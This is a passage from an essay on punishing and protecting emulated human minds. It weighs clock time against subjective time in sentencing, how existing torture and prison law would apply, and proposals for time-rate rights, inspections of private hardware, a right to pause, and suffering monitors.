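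Roache replied that there might be a "humanity gap" between the harshest current sentences and torture, which technology could help to fill. There may be such a gap, but a thousand years of hard labour seems very unlikely to fall within it. Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, had pointed out that most prisoners prefer life in prison to execution, so extra centuries might even benefit them. Schaefer thought that to make those centuries a punishment, the state would have to make them worse than not living at all, which looks like torture. Roache didn't want to make prisoners' lives that bad, but she also thought that for the worst criminals life in prison should not be much better than death. Her position would require keeping prisoners' lives within that narrow range for a thousand years.

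Luke Davies, on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, called the methods a form of torture and said the state should prohibit them, though he admitted he had no principle for telling torture from severe but fair punishment. Anders Sandberg, who was writing a paper with Roache and Hannah Maslen, asked him what made a punishment "grossly inhumane" apart from current cultural standards. Decades in an ordinary prison also change a person's body and personality, and most people accept them. Davies answered that the standard could be principled and still depend on the society. Imprisoning someone for several normal lifetimes is inhumane now, but it might be permissible if everybody lived that long.

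This concession matters a lot for emulations, because they need not age. But it would help justify Roache's sentence only in a society where people ordinarily lived for many subjective millennia, and Sandberg didn't defend the sentence. He thought rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from others were more plausible aims than retribution, and that neither "benefits from adding extra suffering."

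In March 2014, after newspapers had reported the idea as a plan, Roache wrote in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of the methods and was only examining them as a philosopher. She had not decided how far she was a retributivist, but she saw a puzzle for retributivists, because rules against inhumane treatment prevent the state from punishing child torturers in proportion to what they did. Ari Schulman, in The New Atlantis, disputed that the discussion had been neutral, complaining that she had given detailed reasons for harsher punishment and almost none against it. That is a fair description of the first post, which Roache said was much more emotional than her usual writing. Her puzzle is real, but Wallace had already given retributivists an answer, which is to accept that the worst crimes deserve more suffering than any state should inflict.

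The Star (2025) describes Cognify, a more recent concept that uses artificial memories instead of speeding up the mind. Prisoners could choose a few minutes of these memories over an ordinary sentence. Violent offenders might relive their crimes as the victim, and the session might feel like years. Faccini (2026), in *AI in prison and restorative justice*, asks whether this could be compatible with restorative justice. Such a prisoner would have a false belief about how long the punishment had lasted, whereas Roache's convict would have lived through all of it.

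### Four years by which clock

Suppose a court sentences an emulation to four years for fraud. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether these should be clock years or subjective years. If the convict runs at 1,000 times human speed, four clock years contain 4,000 subjective years of imprisonment, while four subjective years pass in 35 hours. Their principle that subjective duration counts favours subjective years, but only to the extent that the purpose of the sentence is the experience of serving it.

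Sentences also serve to protect the public, and for that purpose clock time matters, because 35 hours in prison gives people at human speed only 35 hours of safety. Victims may care about clock time too. In *Altering Prisoners’ Sense of Time*, Thiriot (2017) discusses drugs that could make a short sentence feel very long, and points out that victims might find it hard to see the offender free so soon. Rehabilitation depends instead on subjective time, since that is how long the prisoner has to change.

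The simplest solution is to run prisoners at human speed, so that both ways of counting give the same result. This works well only if the people the prisoner knows also live at human speed. In Hanson's economy most of them would run a thousand times faster, so a convict who served four years at human speed would return to friends who had lived 4,000 years without her. A court there might do better to keep her at her usual speed for four subjective years. To protect slower people as well, it could then pause her until four years had passed by the clock, but her friends would again have lived thousands of years in the meantime.

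Retributivists have a further reason to care about speed. Tomlin (2013), in *Time and Retribution*, suggests that the total amount of a punishment is

P = S × t,

where S is its severity and t is how long it lasts. One might expect retributivists not to mind whether a punishment is long and mild or short and severe, as long as P is what the offender deserves. Tomlin, who is not a committed retributivist, argues that they should prefer the short one. If it is bad for a guilty person to go unpunished, it is better to finish the punishment sooner. He allows that some punishments may be too severe to use at all.

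For biological prisoners, a shorter punishment has to be harsher to be equivalent, but the controller of an emulated mind can shorten a punishment in clock time without changing its harshness, S. If t is subjective time, a retributivist who accepts Tomlin's argument should want the bookkeeper's year to be over in a minute of clock time, provided that the court has already dealt with any appeal. If t is clock time, a subjective year served in one minute is hardly a punishment at all, and making it equal to an ordinary year would mean multiplying S by 525,600.

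### Whether punishment should track experience

Legal scholars have debated a similar problem with biological prisoners. Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive is terrified the whole time, while Insensitive finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber concludes that Sensitive's punishment is harsher, and that retributivists are wrong to think both men get what they deserve. He doesn't conclude that Sensitive should serve less time, since there may be good practical reasons for equal terms.

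Kolber's main argument is that nobody should knowingly cause serious distress without a justification. A theory that ignores distress cannot justify causing it, so it cannot justify punishment. He gives the example of a sadistic warden who puts something in the prison's water that makes the inmates more afraid. If only the length of the sentence and the size of the cell mattered, the warden would be doing nothing wrong.

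The example works just as well with a speed setting. Suppose a prisoner has a year left by the clock, and the warden raises her speed factor from 1 to 1,000. On Kolber's reasoning, the warden has to justify another 999 subjective years of imprisonment. The prisoner would spend those years unable to do anything she wanted to do. That loss could matter even to a reader who agreed with Mogensen that felt duration doesn't matter in itself, and who might therefore say that a steady pain was no worse at the higher speed.

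Several retributivists rejected Kolber's view. Simons (2009) states his position in his title, *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*. Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, agree that people experience the same punishment differently, but deny that this is critically relevant to how a liberal democracy should punish. Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, argues that suffering is a common effect of punishment but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For Gray, an offender deserves a certain punishment, such as a loss of liberty, regardless of how much it hurts. Gray thinks Kolber's view would require lighter sentences for rich and sensitive people than for those toughened by poverty, and considers this absurd result a good reason to reject it.

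Gray's objection is persuasive about sensitivity but applies much less to speed. Sensitivity concerns a prisoner's feelings, which courts can't measure well and prisoners have reason to exaggerate. But a judge could look up the speed factor, because it is a setting on a machine, and could count 1,000 subjective years as a greater loss of liberty than four without asking whether the prisoner minded. An objectivist like Gray can therefore count subjective time. An objectivist who insisted on clock time would have to call Roache's thousand years of hard labour a lighter sentence than a weekend in jail.

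Kolber also argues that even a loss of liberty must be measured against the life the offender would otherwise have had. An emulation that normally runs at 1,000 times human speed would have lived 4,000 subjective years during a four-year sentence. If the prison slows it to human speed, it spends four subjective years in a cell and loses the other 3,996, so counting only the time in the cell would miss nearly all of the punishment.

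A sentence served on pause is a harder case. Kolber describes a man who is under home confinement for a week but never finds out, because he happens to stay indoors. Kolber says that neither this man nor a prisoner in a coma has undergone retributive punishment. By the same reasoning, pausing the bookkeeper for four years would not punish her until she woke up and discovered what she had missed. Gray could count the pause itself as punishment, since he doesn't think punishment requires suffering. But she would have missed four years of other people's company without losing any of her own life, so it is difficult to call the pause equal to four years in prison.

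Even people who agree that experience matters cannot assume that a sentence twice as long is twice as bad. *Retribution and the Experience of Punishment* (Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur, 2010) argues that prisoners adapt, so most of the suffering comes early.

### What existing law would count

Today's laws against cruel punishment were not written with emulations in mind. Most of them protect persons or human beings, and no court has decided whether an emulation is either. If it is neither, the law would treat it as software and torturing it as a use of property. If courts did accept an emulation as a person, they would still have to decide whether to measure its punishment in subjective time or clock time, and whether the law applies to its employer.

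The 1984 UN Convention against Torture covers severe physical or mental pain intentionally inflicted for purposes such as punishment, coercion or getting a confession. It sets no minimum duration, so a minute of agony could be torture whether measured in clock time or subjective time. The choice of measure matters more for isolation, which becomes severe only after a while. Thiriot argues that a drug that slowed a prisoner's sense of time could amount to torture, because it would cut the prisoner off from normal human contact much as solitary confinement does. That seems even more likely for an emulation running too fast to talk to anyone. In an interview excerpted by Gizmodo Australia, Roache mentions that interrogators sometimes keep lights on constantly so that people lose track of time and become more pliable. Police could disorient an emulated suspect far more thoroughly by running it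 fast enough to experience a year alone between two questions.

The convention applies only if a public official inflicts the pain, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it, so it doesn't cover an employer acting alone. But the UN committee that monitors the convention has said that a state can acquiesce in private abuse if it knows about the abuse and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it. A government that let firms torture emulations openly would probably violate the convention under that interpretation. The convention also excludes pain that comes only from lawful sanctions. A government might pass a law allowing thousand-year sentences and claim this exception, though UN experts on torture have generally held that a sanction must also be lawful by international standards.

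The Mandela Rules, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015 and which are not binding, prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. They plainly mean calendar days, since prisoners have always lived through the same number of days as the calendar records. If the limit were applied to emulations in calendar days, it would allow a fast emulation to experience far more than 15 days of solitary confinement, and it would prohibit some confinement that a slow emulation experiences as less than 15 days. The table shows both problems, along with the 25-year limit discussed below.

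| Limit | Speed factor | What she lives through if clock time counts | Clock time that passes if subjective time counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days of isolation | 525,600 | 21,600 years | 2.5 seconds |
| 15 days of isolation | 0.001 | 22 minutes | 41 years |
| 25 years before a review | 525,600 | 13 million years | 25 minutes |
| 25 years before a review | 0.001 | 9 days | 25,000 years |

If the limit on solitary confinement were counted in clock time, a prison could keep a fast emulation alone for what felt longer than recorded history. A slow emulation that experienced only one night alone would be counted as having spent almost a year in solitary. Counting subjective days makes much more sense, because the limit exists to protect prisoners' minds. The rules are for prisons, so they would apply to a company that ran a prison for the state but not to an employer that confined emulations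 in its own cell.

The 25-year figure comes from *Vinter and Others v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2013. Roache had described a 30-year minimum as the most severe sentence in Britain, but a commenter pointed out that a judge can also send a murderer to prison for life with no chance of parole. Three murderers challenged these life sentences. The court held that a life sentence is inhuman or degrading unless the prisoner has some prospect of release and can have the sentence reviewed. It noted support in other countries' law for holding the first review within 25 years. In 2017 the same court decided that Britain's power to release prisoners in exceptional circumstances met this requirement.

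One of the court's reasons was that the case for keeping someone in prison can change during a long sentence. A prisoner changes with subjective time, so an emulation should get its review after 25 subjective years. Roache's convict would reach that point about 13 minutes into the sentence, and the reviewers would have to either run at the same speed or pause the sentence while they deliberated. If they waited 25 calendar years, the thousand-year sentence would have ended long before. *Vinter* might not apply at all, because a thousand-year sentence has an end and an emulation could live to see it.

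A private controller could not be a defendant in a case like *Vinter*, because the European Court of Human Rights hears cases against states. But states must also protect people from private cruelty. In 1998 the court ruled against Britain after a jury acquitted a man who had repeatedly caned his stepson. An emulation could use that precedent against a government that did not protect her from her employer.

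The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual punishments". Kolber mentions *Weems v. United States*, a 1910 case in which the Supreme Court held that at least 12 years of labour in chains was out of proportion to the offence of falsifying an official document. Prisoners have seldom won by objecting only to the length of a sentence. Thiriot cites the law professor Richard Frase, who counted one victory in six such cases at the Supreme Court since 1980. A second important victory came in 2010, when the court barred life without parole for young offenders who had not killed anyone.

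American courts count prison terms by the calendar, but their reasons for caring about time would often support counting subjective time. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a 30-day limit on punitive isolation in Arkansas. Its reasoning was about what a prisoner goes through, since a cell that is bearable for a few days might be intolerably cruel after weeks or months.

The Eighth Amendment restrains governments, not private employers. In 1977 the Supreme Court declined to apply it even to paddling in public schools, because the paddling was not punishment for a crime. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, does apply to private owners, but it has an exception for punishing convicts. Ordinary laws against assault and false imprisonment would also apply to the employer if the bookkeeper counts as a person. But Kolber notes that in American law people can generally sue for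 false imprisonment only if they knew at the time that they were confined. A paused emulation would not know this, so an employer that paused her for ten years might not owe her anything under that rule.

### A right to run at human speed

Sandberg has suggested that emulations might need *time-rate rights*. In a 2013 talk, reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he raised the possibility of a right to live in real time, so that an emulation could deal with the rest of society. In a related paper he argued that human rights mostly depend on contact with other people and institutions, and that an emulation running much faster or slower than they do is cut off from them. He thought emulations might also need a right to communicate with the world outside their simulation.

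Such rights would stop an employer from slowing its workers until a 30-day deadline felt like 43 minutes to them, or anyone from isolating a person by speed alone. They would not protect an emulation from torture at human speed.

Hanson objects to such protections in *Random Rights Are Bad*, on Overcoming Bias. He compares them to a law requiring every meal to come with a waiter and a tablecloth, which would close the food trucks and leave only expensive restaurants. Requiring emulations to run at human speed or faster would make life about a thousand times more expensive for one that could afford only a thousandth of that speed, so fewer emulations would exist. Hanson adds that the same argument for a minimum would justify forbidding people today to live in remote places.

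One commenter replied that emulations could waive the right. It would then protect people from being slowed down by others, while a retiree could still choose to run slowly. This answers Hanson's examples fairly well, but an employer could refuse to hire anyone who didn't sign a waiver. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is weak protection when one unusually compliant person can be copied into a huge workforce.

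A better version might let emulations cancel the waiver at any time. If a retiree running at 0.001 of human speed asked to speed up and the change took a day, the retiree would experience a wait of 86 seconds. The extra computing would cost about $2,000 for a month at human speed, by the lowest estimate, and a small reserve fund could cover it at least until the retiree found a lawyer.

The bookkeeper cannot feel her own speed, so she would also need a clock she could trust. A public time service could send out signed messages that nobody else could forge. If her employer sped her up, the next message would seem to take hours or days to arrive, and she would know something was wrong, unless the employer had started her from an old backup and was replaying saved messages. If her employer slowed her down, it could hold the messages back and deliver them at the rate she expected. The messages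 would therefore help to reveal fast isolation but not the slowing that prevents strikes. In either case, she would still need someone to complain to.

### Inspecting private computers

Bostrom and Shulman think that society will need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a mind, including privately owned computers. Somebody could create, imprison and mistreat people inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. They propose an equivalent of child protection services. Such a service could reach thieves, secretive employers and owners of private hells, who are unlikely to respect a list of rights.

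Inspections would threaten privacy. The proposed solution is an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to the machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit, so the owner's business secrets and the emulations' private conversations would never leave the building. Its source code could be public, so that everyone could check how it worked.

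Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, though, and repeated questions can reveal a lot. Since 2^20 is a little over a million, the answers to 20 well-chosen questions are enough to identify one person among a million. A government that could rewrite the list of crimes before each visit could use the inspector to find its critics. The law would have to fix the questions in advance and limit them to crimes such as torture and unlawful copying.

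Visits would also have to be very frequent. If a controller runs a year of punishment in one minute, an inspector who checks at one random moment each day has a 1 in 1,440 chance of catching it. The inspector would need to monitor the machine continuously, or the hardware would have to keep a record that its owner couldn't alter. An owner might also use encryption to hide the computation, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that such hiding could become easier in a digital world.

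The number of machines to inspect depends on how much computing a brain needs. At the lowest estimate, one H100 could run a person at human speed, so a thief could run a stolen emulation in a spare room. At the middle estimate, it would take 1,000 H100s, and inspectors could concentrate on data centres. Simulating a year in a minute would need an enormous installation on any estimate, so the fastest punishments would be the easiest to locate. Cheaper and more efficient hardware would make emulations harder to find.

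When inspectors found a victim, they could move her to a safe machine, though her captor might still have another copy.

### A right to stop

A right to end one's own run would limit how bad a simulated hell could get, and would stop the longest punishments in particular, because anyone who found existence worse than nothing could end it. Early proposals for emulation rights concentrated on the opposite danger, being shut down against one's will. George Dvorsky's list, in the same Gizmodo article, begins with a right against this, though it also includes self-determination. Sandberg worried about emulations that could not express a wish either way. BioEdge quotes him as saying that if nobody may pull the plug on a biological patient, nobody may do it to that patient's emulation, so society might end up caring for many emulated patients with no hope of a cure.

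Backups make the right difficult to enforce. If the bookkeeper ended her run, her employer could restart her from yesterday's backup. The right would have to cover every saved copy of her, or at least forbid anyone to restart one without permission. It could also harm the people it is meant to protect. An employer who wanted to get rid of a troublesome worker could make her miserable until she chose to stop, and someone in severe pain may choose death even if a day's rest would have changed her mind.

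Unlike biological people, emulations can stop without dying. A right to pause would let an emulated person end the pain at once and remain intact, and an independent reviewer could then wake them on another machine and ask what they wanted. Hardware makers could build in a signal that paused an emulation at its request, so that nobody would have to read its thoughts. But an owner could remove the signal, so enforcing the right would still require some kind of inspection.

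Prisoners would need different rules on pausing. If a court counted sentences by the clock, a convict with a right to pause could skip a four-year term and wake up free. If it counted subjective time, pausing would only postpone the rest of the sentence. A state that allowed pausing in that case would have to accept that some prisoners might never finish their sentences. If it refused, it would have to watch for prisoners whose lives had become unbearable.

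### Preventing suffering before it starts

Saad and Bradley, in *Digital suffering*, propose a strategy they call Access Monitor Prevent. The first step is to build only digital minds whose experiences people can infer from what their software is doing. They defend this step with an argument related to Chalmers's case about replacing neurons one at a time, and think it favours brain emulations over less familiar designs. A monitor would then watch for states associated with suffering in humans and keep the mind from entering them.

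The monitor is the only one of these protections that would help an emulation suffering by accident, perhaps because of a faulty scan. It would also stop a careless employer from hurting workers without meaning to. It could not stop a deliberate torturer, who would run the emulation on hardware without the monitor.

The monitor would also be far more intrusive than an inspector who reports yes or no, because it would have to track every emulation's feelings all the time. People sometimes want to suffer a little. The bookkeeper might prefer to grieve for a friend, and a monitor that intervened whenever she was sad would be changing her against her will. It would probably have to act only on extreme pain, or ask her first.

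A reliable detector of suffering could also help someone inflict it. A controller who worried that the bookkeeper was getting used to her punishment could use the detector to measure exactly how much she was suffering. So it might be safer to let the monitor pause an emulation in extreme pain without giving the owner any reading.
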